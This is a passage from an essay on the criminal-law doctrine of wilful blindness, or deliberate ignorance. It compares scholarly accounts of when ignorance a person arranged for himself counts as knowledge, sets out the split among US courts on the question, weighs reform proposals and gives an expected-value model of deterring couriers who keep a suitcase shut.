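A further advantage concerns fair warning. People can reasonably complain if a court punishes them for something they had no way of knowing was an offence. Someone who stays ignorant in order to have a defence cannot make that complaint, because he must already think there is something to defend himself against. Husak and Callender add that he is more likely to realise he is breaking the law than a person who acts knowingly. Bill must know what is in the suitcase to be guilty, but he need not know that carrying it is a crime.

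None of this shows that Ed is as culpable as Bill, and Husak and Callender do not claim that it does. They found only one explicit argument for the equal-culpability thesis. In a textbook, Rollin Perkins and Ronald Boyce argue that no honest person would deliberately avoid the truth for fear of learning that his plan was illegal. Husak and Callender reply that this proves Ed is dishonest, but that some dishonest people are worse than others. They suspend judgment on the thesis and expect that some people who fit their definition will be as culpable as knowing offenders, some less and some more.

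They suspect that a great many deliberately ignorant people are less culpable than those who know, because usually only people with minor parts in a crime can realistically stay ignorant. A courier who carries drugs for other people's profit may be able to avoid knowing what he is carrying, but the organiser can hardly avoid knowing what he is selling. That may be true of drug smuggling, but in a large company the person at the top may find it easiest to stay ignorant, as CarCo's chief executive did.

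The requirement excludes some people who seem very culpable. Wieland describes a conductor on a Nazi transport train who suspects that something is wrong with his work but never asks about the passengers, and so does not know that he is taking them to concentration camps. If he keeps quiet because he could not bear the answer, and never thinks about a future trial, he does not fit Husak and Callender's definition. A prosecutor could still call him reckless, but it would be strange if he became guilty of something worse only by thinking about his legal position.

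Hellman objects that the motive requirement also includes people it should leave out. She argues that a motive-based account cannot distinguish the lawyer and the doctor from the courier, whom everyone in this debate assumes to be culpable. Lawyers may not knowingly present false testimony, so the one who cuts his client short wants to be able to say he did not know the testimony was false. The doctor may likewise want to be able to say she believed her patient. In both cases, this is the motive Husak and Callender look for in Ed.

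### What the person would have done with the facts

Wieland credits Luban and Michaels with the test of what the ignorant person would have done if he had known. The version Sarch criticises adds a second condition, that the person must be responsible for not knowing. This condition answers one objection to the simpler version. Carol might well have carried the suitcase even if she had been certain about the drugs, but she had no way of opening it. She is therefore not responsible for her ignorance, and the test does not imply that she is as culpable as Bill.

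The test separates a schemer, who keeps himself ignorant as cover for something he means to do anyway, from a person who cannot face the truth but would stop if made to face it. It gives a better result for the conductor than Husak and Callender's definition does. If he would have kept running the trains after learning where they went, he is as culpable as a colleague who knew, whether or not he stayed ignorant with a trial in mind.

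The defence lawyer is a harder case for the test. Suppose he would have refused to call his client as a witness if he had known that the client was going to lie. The test then spares him, which seems right. But it also spares Sarch's character Jeff, who could not commit the crime with full knowledge and avoids the facts so that he can go through with it. Both men know that the truth would stop them, and both avoid learning it. If the lawyer has done his job and Jeff has cheated his own conscience, the difference must lie in why one was entitled to stay ignorant and the other was not, which the test does not take into account.

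Sarch's objection uses a second version of Patty, who is so afraid of losing her son that she would have driven the crate across town even if he had told her it contained drugs. Under the test, she is as culpable as a mother who knew. Yet she did exactly what the first Patty did, for the same reason and with the same suspicion. The two differ only in what they would have done if he had told them.

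Another of his examples, in a version that a referee suggested to Wieland, shows how the test can go wrong by accident. Painful memories make Joe fly into a rage whenever he thinks about campfire safety. He has a barbecue in a park, forgets to put out the fire, and starts a forest fire. If he had remembered that he ought to put it out, he would have been angry enough to burn down the park on purpose. He would therefore have caused the fire either way, but he actually caused it by forgetting.

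Wieland rejects Sarch's more general complaint that any test of this kind punishes people for their character. Ed's actual motive for his trip is to make easy money, and what he would have done in other circumstances only helps us see how bad that motive is. But Wieland accepts that the second Patty and the revised story about Joe are problems for the test, and he replaces it.

### Whether the choice to stay ignorant was justified

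According to Hellman, a person who contrives his own ignorance is only sometimes as culpable as one who knows. She proposes that his ignorance is culpable when the decision to maintain or cultivate it is unjustified. For a defence lawyer who stays ignorant, the question is then whether it is good for defence lawyers to work this way, not whether he wanted to be able to deny knowing.

There is a strong case that a lawyer can have a good motive for not finding out whether a client is lying. Accused people need someone to put their side to the jury, whose task is to decide whether they are telling the truth. A lawyer who cross-examined every client and dropped the account of any he disbelieved would be deciding the case before the trial. A doctor can have a similar motive for not questioning whether a patient is really in pain. Doctors often have no good way to measure pain, and one who treated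 every patient as a suspect would leave some people with real pain untreated.

The justification has limits. If patient after patient arrives with the same story, pays in cash and asks for the same pills, honest patients no longer gain much from the doctor's trust, and many other people could be hurt. A company's lawyer is also in a different position from a defence lawyer, who usually deals with something that has already happened, because the company's lawyer may be able to stop a fraud that is still going on.

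Hellman's account handles the landlord's case well. Because the landlord is justified in not investigating, his ignorance cannot substitute for knowledge, but he could still be reckless if he goes on renting out the house. Simons similarly proposes that courts should at least require a finding that the defendant culpably chose to remain ignorant, even if they do not require the particular motive of escaping liability.

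People whose choice to stay ignorant is only slightly unjustified are harder to classify. Sarch's drug manufacturer was nearly justified in skipping its safety study. If every unjustified choice to stay ignorant counts as culpable blindness, the manufacturer falls in the same category as the courier, although it seems much less to blame. Patty may be in the same position, since saving a family is a serious reason but perhaps not enough to outweigh the risk to the people who would use the drugs. Hellman's question could be made one of degree, so that a nearly justified choice carries little blame, but a court would then again need to decide how much blame is enough.

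Her account must also require that the ignorance be *contrived*. If any unjustified failure to look were enough, the lazy accountant would again be a party to his client's fraud.

### Whether the two motives are equally bad

Wieland objects that the other theories consider only the ignorant person's motives, although the motives of knowing offenders also vary widely. One conductor who knows where the passengers are going may be a Nazi who thinks it right to take them there. Another may know that it is wrong but be too weak to give up his job, and a third may not care. These conductors do not seem equally blameworthy, so whether an ignorant conductor is as blameworthy as a knowing one depends on which knowing conductor he is compared with. Wieland concludes that the equal-culpability thesis holds if and only if the ignorant person and the knowing person act from equally bad motives.

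This changes how blame is explained as well as who is blamed. Sarch attributes Ed's guilt to two failings, breaching a duty to inquire and recklessly making the trip. Wieland thinks it depends only on how bad Ed's motive was for what he did as a whole, so he avoids the objection that one fault is being counted twice.

Wieland measures how bad a motive is with a test borrowed from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. On her view, a philanthropist who would still give if she had far less money deserves more praise than one who gives only when conditions suit her. Wieland applies the same idea to wrongdoing and asks whether the person would still have done wrong if doing the right thing had been easier. The more of these easier situations in which a person would still do wrong, the worse his motive. Patty would not have driven the crate if refusing had posed no danger to her relationship with her son,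 so her motive is not bad. The same is true of the second Patty, who failed the earlier test.

Sarch uses Patty as an example of a deliberately ignorant person who is less culpable than her knowing counterpart. On Wieland's account, however, the thesis is true of her, because a mother who knew about the drugs and drove them across town solely to keep her son has the same motive as Patty. The two are therefore equally blameworthy, though neither is very blameworthy.

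Carol's case shows why this is a problem for criminal law. Suppose she wants the fee as much as Bill does, and both would turn down the job in the same easier circumstances. Their motives are then equally bad, although she thinks there is a one-in-five chance of drugs and he is practically certain. Wieland allows that a more confident person may be more to blame because he shows greater disregard for others. But his test varies only how hard it is to do the right thing, not how sure the person is. A court that relied on the test alone would lose the distinction between recklessness and knowledge, and Ed's refusal to open the suitcase would add nothing to his culpability.

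Much also depends on what makes the right thing easier, and Wieland leaves a full account of this for another occasion. Ed might refuse to carry the suitcase for $20, and a smaller fee is easier to turn down. If that counts in his favour, it counts in favour of nearly everyone who commits a crime for money, including hired killers. Bill would also refuse $20, so the comparison between him and Ed is unaffected, but the test is a poor measure of how bad either of them is. Wieland's account of degrees also requires counting possible situations, and there is no obvious way to do that.

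The table applies the four accounts to the five people. Where a verdict depends on a fact the story leaves open, the table gives the condition.

| | Husak and Callender: did he want to keep a defence? | Luban: would he have gone ahead knowing? | Hellman: was staying ignorant justified? | Wieland: would he have done it if the right thing were easier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | Yes | Yes, unless the sight of drugs would have stopped him | No | Yes, if he would do it without needing the money |
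| Defence lawyer | Yes, if he wants deniability | No, if he would never use testimony he knew to be false | Yes | No, if he would ask were it harmless to his client |
| Pain doctor | Perhaps | No, if she would refuse a patient she knew to be lying | Yes, until the warning signs mount up | No, if she would test were it harmless to honest patients |
| Frightened landlord | No | Perhaps, since he may be too afraid to evict | Yes | No, if only fear of the tenant holds him back |
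| Parent | No | No for the first Patty, yes for the second | Arguable | No |

No account in the table handles every case well, but Hellman's does best with the lawyer, the doctor and the landlord. Its main difficulty is where to draw the line for people who are nearly justified, whereas each of the other accounts makes culpability depend on the wrong thing in at least one case.

### The division among American courts

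American judges have argued mostly about Husak and Callender's version of the question. Simons reports that two federal appeals courts, the First Circuit in *United States v. Griffin* (2008) and the Eleventh Circuit in *United States v. Crabtree* (2018), appear to require a motive to escape liability. The Eleventh Circuit held that ignorance counts only if the defendant purposely stayed ignorant to have a defense in a later prosecution. Georgia's state courts seem to agree. The Ninth Circuit rejected the requirement in *United States v. Heredia* (2007), and most formulations of the doctrine leave it out.

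A courier who kept the suitcase shut only to spare his conscience could therefore be guilty of the offence that requires knowledge in California but not, if the jurors believed him, in Florida. Jurors may seldom believe him, however, because almost anyone who avoids learning that he is committing a crime can expect his ignorance to help him if the police arrive.

Simons thinks the doctrine becomes very broad without the requirement. The two conditions in *Global-Tech* do not depend on the reason for avoiding the truth, so they would cover someone who avoided it to escape physical harm, as the landlord does. The *Heredia* majority tried to prevent this result by saying that deliberate avoidance does not include "[a] decision influenced by coercion, exigent circumstances or lack of meaningful choice". Simons finds the scope of this exception unclear, as did a judge who wrote a separate opinion.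 It probably protects the landlord but does little for the other three, since nobody has coerced the doctor or the lawyer, and Patty had a choice, however painful.

He also reports that the differences between the courts appear to have narrowed in more recent cases, perhaps because of *Global-Tech*. The justices in that case did not make motive a condition, but they relied on it in weighing the evidence. They could not fathom why Pentalpha's chief executive had withheld information from his lawyer "other than to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". Courts on either side of the split can accept motive as evidence that a person avoided the truth deliberately and was not merely careless. But *Crabtree* came seven years after *Global-Tech*, so the narrowing has not removed the stricter rule.

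### Leaving motives to the judge who passes sentence

In *Criminally Ignorant*, Sarch argues that motives should play almost no part in the verdict. He defends this motive-free approach to culpability with arguments about how legal institutions should be designed and about the interests of defendants.

There are good reasons to leave motive to sentencing rather than make it part of the definition of the crime. Legislatures have to define crimes in advance, in terms that jurors can apply to strangers. Whether a man carried a suitcase of drugs for money, love or excitement can be very hard to prove, and it makes no difference to the people who use the drugs. A judge choosing a sentence has more room to consider such things. Letting jurors weigh motives could also harm defendants, because jurors who may be lenient towards a sympathetic motive may also be severe towards one they dislike. An unpopular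 defendant could then be convicted of a more serious crime than someone else who did the same thing.

Sarch can hold that motives are irrelevant to guilt and still protect the landlord, because the danger is a fact about his situation that makes inquiring more burdensome and his failure to inquire less serious. The danger would count even if he were callous and never thought about it. Patty is harder to protect in this way, because the burden on her consists of how much her son's trust matters to her. A court could treat the damage to their relationship as a burden of checking, like the landlord's danger, but it would then be taking much of her motive into account.

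Dsouza doubts that moral ideas can support the legal doctrine as directly as Sarch hopes. As he reads the book, Sarch is encouraged by a close connection between moral blame and the culpability that courts assign, since a sound account of moral blame could then support an account of legal culpability. A rule that ignores motive strains that connection. In ordinary life, we would first ask Patty why she did not look inside the crate. If a court may not ask that before it convicts her, its verdict is poor evidence of how much blame she deserves, and equal moral blame does not directly justify an equal conviction.

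Sentencing can correct for some of this. The law firm Skadden (2016) describes the prosecution of a company's chief lawyer whose chief executive had organised a fraud. The court found that the lawyer had asked "no questions lest his suspicion rise to a certainty". It called him the least culpable of the defendants and sentenced him to probation with six months of home detention, a lighter sentence than the others received. But the court acknowledged that any felony conviction is devastating for a lawyer. He may also have cared more about the conviction itself than about its consequences, since it marks him as a man who knowingly took part in a fraud. Where a statute fixes a minimum sentence, as American drug laws often do, a judge may be unable to make this adjustment.

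The same case also shows how little a motive can prove. The court had to consider whether the lawyer stood to gain from the fraud, and held that he did because the chief executive controlled his career. Skadden objects that, on this reasoning, a company's lawyer would always stand to gain from an executive's fraud. Almost every employee's career depends on a boss, whether the employee is honest or not, so a court cannot use that motive to identify who avoided the truth.

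### Ignorance kept to protect someone else

Some people decline information so that nobody else can get it from them. A volunteer at a women's refuge may prefer not to hear where a resident is moving to, in case the resident's violent husband asks. She is not deliberately ignorant in the legal sense, because knowing the address would not make anything she does a crime. But the same motive can lead someone to ignore a suspicion that does matter legally. In a country where it is an offence knowingly to shelter a wanted man, a woman who suspects that her lodger is wanted might not ask his real name, because she would find it hard to lie to the police.

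Like Ed, she wants to be able to say truthfully that she does not know, but for the lodger's sake. Husak and Callender's requirement does not cover her, because it concerns a wish to avoid blame or liability for oneself. Under the test of what she would have done, she is probably as culpable as a landlady who knew, since she would have sheltered him even if she had known. On Wieland's view, a knowing landlady moved by the same loyalty would be no worse than she is.

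Hellman's question seems the right one here, because protecting others is not always a good reason to stay ignorant. A gang's bookkeeper may avoid learning what the payments are for so that he cannot betray his friends if the police arrest him. Like the volunteer, he is protecting others, but the police have a legitimate claim to what he could have told them, whereas the violent husband has no right to the address. Whether the landlady is justified likewise depends on who is looking for her lodger and what they will do to him. She has an excellent reason not to ask his name if she is hiding a refugee from a murderous government, but not if she is hiding a murderer from a fair trial.

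A defence lawyer stays ignorant so that he remains free to put his client's account to the jury. He does not need to stay ignorant to keep the client's secrets from the police, because courts generally cannot force him to reveal what the client tells him in confidence. His ignorance benefits the client, but it also spares him a painful conflict of duties, so the best-known example of principled ignorance includes a self-protective motive.

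### Mixed motives

People seldom have just one reason for not looking. The doctor may not want to humiliate honest patients, and may also like the income from the dishonest ones. CarCo's chief executive cited the cost of an investigation, but he surely also wanted to be able to say that nobody had told him about the emissions tests. Wieland argues that blame then depends on the combined strength of all the reasons the person acts on. This is a reasonable view of moral blame, but a jury needs a test it can apply.

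If any self-protective motive were enough, the defence lawyer would be guilty. But nearly everyone would be acquitted if that motive had to be the only one, because almost any check takes a little time or money, which gives people another reason to avoid it. A better test is whether the person would have stayed ignorant for the acceptable reason alone. If the doctor would have trusted her patients just as readily had she earned nothing from their prescriptions, the income made no difference to her choice, and her ignorance should not count as knowledge.

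Jurors can look for evidence of her motive in how she behaves when only one of the two reasons applies. They might find that she is just as trusting of patients who bring her no extra money, or that she checks those patients' stories carefully. The Seventh Circuit similarly compared Tantchev's neglect of the containers with the care he took in his trucking business. CarCo's executive fails a similar test, because the cost of an investigation does not explain his order never to mention the subject again.

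An acceptable reason for not looking must also be strong enough to justify the risk. A person may have a sincere reason, such as not wanting to be late for lunch, that would have been enough by itself to stop him from checking but is far too weak to do so. His sincerity shows only that he was not scheming. Under Hellman's account his choice remains unjustified, and in Yaffe's model a slight inconvenience in checking makes only a small difference to how little regard for others he shows.

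The prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so it should bear the risk of uncertainty about which reason was decisive. If jurors think the landlord's fear, the doctor's trust or the lawyer's duty might have been enough on its own, and that reason was a good one, they should not treat the ignorance as knowledge. They could still find the person reckless if the statute allows it, but many do not. Under those that don't, a jury that thinks Patty did something wrong may have to choose between convicting her of knowingly distributing drugs and acquitting her.

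## Proposals for a lesser offence or a lower grade of fault

Patty's jury has no option between conviction and acquittal because the legislature has not provided one. Several scholars want legislatures to create a lesser offence or require a lower grade of fault. Some of them also think that courts have no authority to fill the gap by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, however blameworthy the defendant is.

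### The objection of legality

Under the principle of legality, a court may punish a person only for something that was already a crime when he did it. Disputes about the principle usually concern conduct, such as whether publishing a directory of prostitutes is an offence when no statute mentions it, but Husak and Callender apply it to states of mind. They argue that if a statute forbids *knowingly* possessing drugs, someone who possesses them unknowingly has not committed that crime, even if he is as culpable as someone who has.

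Husak and Callender compare Ed with an assassin whose shot misses. Many theorists think the assassin is as culpable as a murderer, because only luck prevented the death. But nobody concludes that a court may convict him of murder, which requires a killing. Husak and Callender also cite a provision of Nazi criminal law that let judges punish an act that no statute covered, by applying the statute whose basic idea fitted it best. In their view, convicting Ed because he is as bad as Bill relies on the same kind of analogy, although Ed has done the act that the statute forbids.

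Ed can hardly complain that he had no warning, and Husak and Callender worry more that political pressure will stretch the word "knowingly" for whichever crimes the public fears most. The majority in *Jewell* reasoned that acquitting defendants like Jewell would frustrate Congress's aim of dealing with "the growing menace of drug abuse". Husak and Callender ask whether anyone would propose to stop convicting such defendants once the menace stopped growing. They note that, according to most surveys, marijuana use peaked in 1979, three years after the decision. They also point out that most convictions of wilfully ignorant defendants in the years before they wrote involved drugs. The prevalence of drug cases is weak evidence of political pressure, because people who carry closed cases for strangers have more opportunity than most to avoid knowing what they are doing.

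Sarch agrees that the doctrine can seem to conflict with the principle of legality, since courts use it to convict people who do not literally meet every element of the crime. He answers that legislatures can write the doctrine into statute where the courts' defences of it fall short. They would still have to decide when doing so is just, and Sarch's test is whether the defendant's culpability is identical in type and degree to the culpability legislators meant to guard against when they defined the crime. A courier's tax fraud cannot substitute for knowledge of the drugs, even if he is as bad a man as Bill, because it is the wrong type of fault. By the same test, Sarch rejects the felony murder rule, under which a robber can be guilty of murder if someone dies during the robbery, even if he never meant to kill.

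Some legislatures have already done what Sarch suggests. Simons cites a Minnesota statute on environmental crime that lets prosecutors prove knowledge with evidence that a person took "affirmative steps to shield the person from relevant information". CarCo's chief executive took such a step when he ordered his advisers never to mention the emissions tests again. If the same rule applied to drugs, it would probably not cover Ed, who merely left a suitcase shut. A 1988 federal law allows the government to seize vehicles used in drug offences unless the owner shows that the offence happened without his "knowledge, consent, or willful blindness".

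Critics of the courts can cite these laws as evidence that legislators know how to include deliberate ignorance when they want to. Judges could reply that the Supreme Court accepted a form of the doctrine in 1899, so a later Congress may have expected courts to read "knowingly" the same way. Simons calls the assumption that the doctrine matches what legislators intended "largely unexamined". Whichever side is right, a new statute could justify convictions only in future cases. It could not justify the conviction of Jewell, whom prosecutors charged under a statute that required knowledge and did not mention deliberate ignorance.

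North Carolina's courts have refused to adopt the doctrine (Simons cites *State v. Bogle*, 1989). A defendant there who lacked actual knowledge should be acquitted of an offence that requires it, unless the legislature provides otherwise.

### An offence of failing to inspect

Husak and Callender think deliberately ignorant people deserve punishment, but for what they did wrong. They propose a new statute requiring anyone who suspects he is committing a crime to take reasonable steps to learn the facts. Ed would be guilty of failing to open the suitcase, but not of knowingly possessing drugs.

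They write that the offence would "presumably" be less serious than knowing possession, but they suggest no sentence. Elsewhere they mention a scheme by the legal scholar Paul Robinson that punishes ordinary participants in a crime half or two-thirds as severely as its organisers. Robinson's reduction is for playing a minor part, so Bill would also receive it, and it does not help to determine how much less punishment Ed should receive than Bill.

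Since the offence consists of not checking, it would not matter whether the suitcase contained drugs. The two tourists who each accepted a suitcase, knowing that one was empty, would both be guilty, even though one of them carried nothing illegal. Husak and Callender accept this result, though they admit that prosecutors would find it very hard to prove deliberate ignorance when the suitcase contained no drugs. Punishing people who take a risk but do no harm is not unusual, as drink-driving laws show.

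Jewell might escape conviction because he searched the car before he left. Husak and Callender are unsure whether the law should also require people to look for secret compartments. A prosecutor would reply that Jewell noticed a void in the trunk and could at least have asked Ray what he was carrying. The jury would have to decide how thoroughly a suspicious driver must search, which is easier than deciding whether his ignorance was morally equivalent to knowledge. It would be odd, though, to find that Jewell had searched enough, since Husak and Callender used his case to define wilful ignorance.

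The new offence would not help the jurors in Patty's case, because Husak and Callender count people as wilfully ignorant only if they want to preserve a defence. Patty wanted to keep her son's trust.

### Recklessness instead of knowledge

Other reformers would drop the separate idea of deliberate ignorance. Robbins (1990), in *The Ostrich Instruction*, holds that deliberate ignorance is a form of recklessness, so legislatures that want to punish it should make recklessness enough to convict for the crimes concerned. He wants to convict these defendants "without manipulating the definition of knowledge" (quoted in Husak and Callender). Christopher Sherrin makes a similar proposal for Canadian law in *Wilful Blindness* (2014).

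Jewell would be guilty, because he thought there was probably something illegal in the car and had no good reason to drive it across the border. Carol would be guilty too, although she had no way of opening her case. Patty's jury would have to decide whether moving the crate was a gross departure from what a law-abiding person would do, which the Model Penal Code requires for recklessness.

Husak and Callender object that the reform would catch innocent people. Many firms import lawful goods from countries that produce drugs, and their owners must realise that smugglers could hide something in a shipment. If recklessness were enough, these importers might have to inspect everything to avoid prosecution. The Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness offers them some protection, because it covers only risks that are both substantial and unjustifiable, and shipping coffee is a good reason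 to run a small risk. Husak and Callender reply that it is hard to predict when jurors would think a risk unjustifiable.

Husak and Callender also fear that lowering the knowledge requirement would bring back the law as it stood before the 1970s. The Harrison Act of 1914 first made it a crime to possess narcotics, and in 1922 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a person could be guilty under it without knowing that the substance was a narcotic. Courts came to see this as unjust, and in the 1970s almost every state adopted a uniform statute that required knowledge. But the courts Husak and Callender quote were concerned about people who had no idea what they were holding, like Kennedy's child with the gift-wrapped package. A reckless person is aware of the risk, so a law against reckless possession would not apply to the child.

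The hardest problem is sentencing. If a legislature replaces "knowingly" with "recklessly" and leaves the penalties alone, Carol faces the same punishment as Bill, and the law loses a distinction that most people think matters. Simons therefore says that a reckless offender should receive a lighter sentence, and suggests that some crimes might have two degrees, with knowledge as the more serious. But as Husak and Callender note in passing, a court would still have to decide whether a deliberately ignorant defendant acted knowingly. If it puts Ed in the lower degree, his refusal to look makes no difference and he is convicted of the same offence as Carol. If it puts him in the higher degree, it has to rely on the equal-culpability thesis again.

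### Narrower versions of the doctrine

Robin Charlow, whose 1992 article Simons quotes, would keep the full penalty but convict fewer people. She counts a person as wilfully ignorant only if he

1. has very good information that the fact is true,
2. almost believes it,
3. deliberately avoids learning whether it is true, and
4. does so in order to escape the criminal liability that knowledge would bring.

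Ed thinks there is a 0.4 chance that he is carrying drugs. He does not almost believe it, so he would go free even though he could easily have looked. Jewell's position is less clear. Jurors might infer from Ray's offer of marijuana, the fee and the void that Jewell almost believed he was carrying drugs, and that he did not check the void so that he would have an excuse. But his own search seems to have reassured him, since he expected the border officers to find nothing either.

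Charlow was willing to make an exception for drug importation because she thought the harm drugs do might justify a lower standard. Husak and Callender oppose this because every criminal statute deals with some perceived menace, and requiring knowledge always makes convictions harder to obtain. The requirement would be a poor safeguard if it were relaxed whenever a crime became common.

Simons would narrow the doctrine less than Charlow. He suggests that courts could require a motive to avoid liability or, more broadly, "a highly culpable reason" for not investigating. If Jewell didn't look inside the void because finding marijuana would have cost him the $100, he might satisfy the broader test but not the stricter one. Sarch's restricted thesis would also support a conviction if Jewell's failure to look further was culpable enough. Under each version, a person who meets the test is guilty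 of the knowing offence and faces its full sentence.

Simons also mentions that courts or legislatures could disregard the refusal to look, define knowledge to include the belief that a fact is more likely than not, and punish that belief less severely than near-certainty. Jewell, who thought there was "probably" something illegal in the car, might well be guilty at this lower grade, provided he thought it was probably drugs. Ed would not be, because he put the probability at only 0.4. But the approach is open to Sarch's objection to the Model Penal Code's definition, since it would cover a merely reckless courier who put the probability of drugs at 0.6 and could not check.

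The table compares the results for Jewell, assuming that the jurors believe he did not know about the marijuana.

| Rule | Offence and sentence | Jewell |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit's present doctrine | Knowing possession, full sentence | Guilty if he thought drugs highly probable and deliberately avoided the truth |
| Actual knowledge only | Knowing possession, full sentence | Not guilty |
| Duty to inspect | Failing to inspect, presumably a lighter sentence | Uncertain, because he searched the car |
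| Recklessness | Reckless possession, lighter only if the legislature creates a lower degree | Guilty |
| Charlow's definition | Knowing possession, full sentence | Guilty only if he almost believed it and wanted a defence |
| Highly culpable reason | Knowing possession, full sentence | Depends on why he ignored the void |
| More likely than not | Knowing possession, lighter sentence | Probably guilty |

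### What jurors hear now

Simons would rather suspend the doctrine until researchers have tested it than narrow it. He reached this view after studying hundreds of recent cases and finding many faults in how judges explain the law.

A standard jury instruction in the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, defines "knowingly" as acting voluntarily and intentionally and not by mistake or accident. Jewell drove the car voluntarily and intentionally, but the question at his trial was whether he knew about the marijuana in it. Jurors who followed this definition closely could convict a courier who suspected nothing.

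Judges also blur the line between deliberate ignorance and recklessness. Simons criticises a jury instruction that the Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York, upheld in *United States v. Henry* (2018). The trial judge told jurors that they could convict if the defendant was aware of a high probability that his exports were unlawful and acted with "deliberate disregard of that fact". This is close to the Model Penal Code's wording for recklessness, so a person who had not avoided learning the truth could satisfy the instruction. The judge did tell jurors that negligence, foolishness or a mistake was not enough to convict, but did not tell them the same about recklessness.

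In *United States v. Mathauda* (2014), the Eleventh Circuit said the doctrine requires either that the defendant purposely contrived to avoid learning all the facts, or that he was aware of a high probability of the fact and avoided confirming it. The first alternative requires no suspicion, which is the flaw the dissenters found in the *Jewell* instruction.

Appeal judges often find errors in these instructions and warn trial judges to use them rarely, but Simons reports that they almost never reverse a conviction. Macias, who won a new trial, was an exception. The judges often hold that the error was harmless because there was enough evidence that the defendant actually knew. That evidence does not show that the jurors convicted him because they found that he knew. If the evidence at Jewell's trial could support a finding of either knowledge or deliberate ignorance, some jurors may have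 disbelieved the evidence of knowledge and relied entirely on the faulty part of the instruction.

Simons acknowledges that if courts suspended the doctrine, judges might adopt a looser definition of knowledge, and the same problems would continue less visibly. Another objection is that all legal concepts confuse some jurors, and this one may be no worse than recklessness. He answers that allowing jurors to convict on either knowledge or deliberate ignorance very probably widens criminal liability, and that courts should pause if they care about matching punishment to blame. He is also concerned about who is harmed by the errors. Many commentators say the doctrine helps to convict well-placed white-collar criminals, but prosecutors often use it in drug cases, which fall disproportionately on Black and Latino defendants.

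### Objections to a lesser offence

A lesser offence would answer Child's complaint that a conviction for acting knowingly misdescribes what a deliberately ignorant person did. But the name of the new offence could also mislead, by understating the wrong. "Failing to inspect a suitcase" leaves out the drugs that Ed delivered, and it is a mild name for what CarCo's chief executive did when he silenced his advisers. "Reckless possession" is more informative, but it describes Ed and Carol in the same words. A legislature could reduce the problem by naming the offence after both parts of the wrong, for example "transporting drugs in deliberate ignorance".

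A lesser offence would also require jurors to separate deliberate ignorance from both knowledge and recklessness. At present, they do not have to agree on whether a defendant like Jewell knew or had chosen not to find out, because either finding leads to the same verdict. It is doubtful how well jurors can tell even the existing grades of fault apart, and those who could not agree about a courier who in fact knew might settle on the middle offence as a compromise. But the verdict would record what the jurors had decided, and if they had rejected the evidence of knowledge, appeal judges could no longer rely on that evidence to excuse a faulty instruction on deliberate ignorance.

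A third difficulty is that some ignorant offenders deserve more punishment than some who know. Husak and Callender quote Robbins as saying that deliberate ignorance may show greater culpability than knowledge in some situations. CarCo's executive, who kept himself ignorant for the sake of a new headquarters, seems worse than a courier who knowingly carries drugs because a creditor has threatened him. The executive may still be slightly less culpable than one who did the same thing knowingly, so the case for a lesser offence is not refuted. But the two ranges of sentence should overlap. If the maximum were ten years for knowing offences and six for ignorant ones, a judge could give the executive five years and the frightened courier two.

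A high minimum sentence for the knowing offence would prevent this. If the minimum were seven years, the courier would always receive more than the executive. But it would also make convicting Ed of the knowing offence more dangerous, since he might serve years that only Bill deserves. Removing the minimum for people with small parts in a crime would help both couriers without requiring jurors to decide which of them knew.

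## Deterrence and people who arrange their own ignorance

A legislature could decide that Ed is less culpable than Bill and still refuse to let him off, because letting him off would encourage other couriers to keep the case shut. Sarch offers this deterrence argument alongside his argument about culpability. He writes that if ignorance always prevented conviction, people would have a clear incentive to commit crimes without finding out what they were doing, since they could keep the profit and escape punishment.

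Judges worry most about clever offenders. In *United States v. Jinwright* (2012), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the tax evasion convictions of two former pastors, Anthony and Harriet Jinwright, who Judge Wilkinson wrote had left millions of dollars of taxable income off their returns. South Carolina Law Review's *United States v. Jinwright, No. 10-5289 and No. 10-5290* lists what the church gave Mr Jinwright on top of his salary, including a luxury car, his children's tuition and a housing allowance of at least $130,000 a year. The court approved the jury instruction on wilful blindness over the couple's objection, according to a case digest by Midpage. Simons quotes the court's reasoning that letting "the most clever, inventive, and sophisticated wrongdoers" hide behind ignorance "would be an injustice in its own right". That is partly a complaint about fairness, since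 clumsier offenders would go to prison for the same thing, but others would also copy the trick if it worked.

Sarch takes his example of senior bankers before the 2008 crisis from Rakoff's *Why Have No High-Level Executives Been Prosecuted?* (2014). In Rakoff's view, the bankers might have asked why securities built on doubtful mortgages kept their triple-A ratings, but he stressed that he had no opinion on whether any particular executive had committed fraud.

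### What ignorance is worth to a courier

Suppose Ed will earn $1,000 for the trip and now thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the case contains drugs. If it does, the police have one chance in ten of catching him. The sentence for knowingly carrying drugs would be as bad for him as losing $20,000. He can open the case for free, and he cares only about his own gains and losses.

If Ed opens the case and finds drugs, carrying it is worth $1,000 minus a tenth of $20,000, a loss of $1,000, so he hands it back. Looking is therefore worth 0.3 × $1,000, or $300, because he earns the fee only if the case is clean. If ignorance excuses him, leaving the case shut is worth the full $1,000, so he would pay up to $700 to avoid finding out.

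His employers gain as well. A courier who knew about the drugs would want more than $2,000 for the trip, so if ignorance were an excuse, smugglers could save money by handing out locked cases.

Now suppose the law punishes Ed as if he knew. Leaving the case shut then has an expected value of $1,000 − 0.7 × 0.1 × $20,000 = −$400, so he does better to look.

To find the smallest penalty that has this effect, let *G* be the fee, *p* the chance that there are drugs, *q* the chance of being caught with them and *F* the penalty for carrying them in deliberate ignorance. Not looking is worth *G* − *pqF*, and looking is worth (1 − *p*)*G*. Looking is better when *pqF* is greater than *pG*, which means when

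*F* > *G/q*.

Here that is $10,000. The *p* cancels, as it did in Yaffe's model. It also takes at least $10,000 to deter Bill, who already knows about the drugs and whose trip is worth *G* − *qF*.

| Penalty for carrying drugs in deliberate ignorance | Value of not looking | Value of looking | Ed's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $300 | Keep the case shut |
| $8,000 | $440 | $300 | Keep the case shut |
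| $10,000 | $300 | $300 | Either |
| $12,000 | $160 | $300 | Look |
| $20,000 | −$400 | $300 | Look |

### How severe the penalty has to be

Deterrence therefore requires Ed's penalty to be at least the minimum that would deter Bill, but the two penalties need not be equal. A legislature could set the penalty at $20,000 for knowing couriers and $12,000 for deliberately ignorant ones, and Ed would still open the case.

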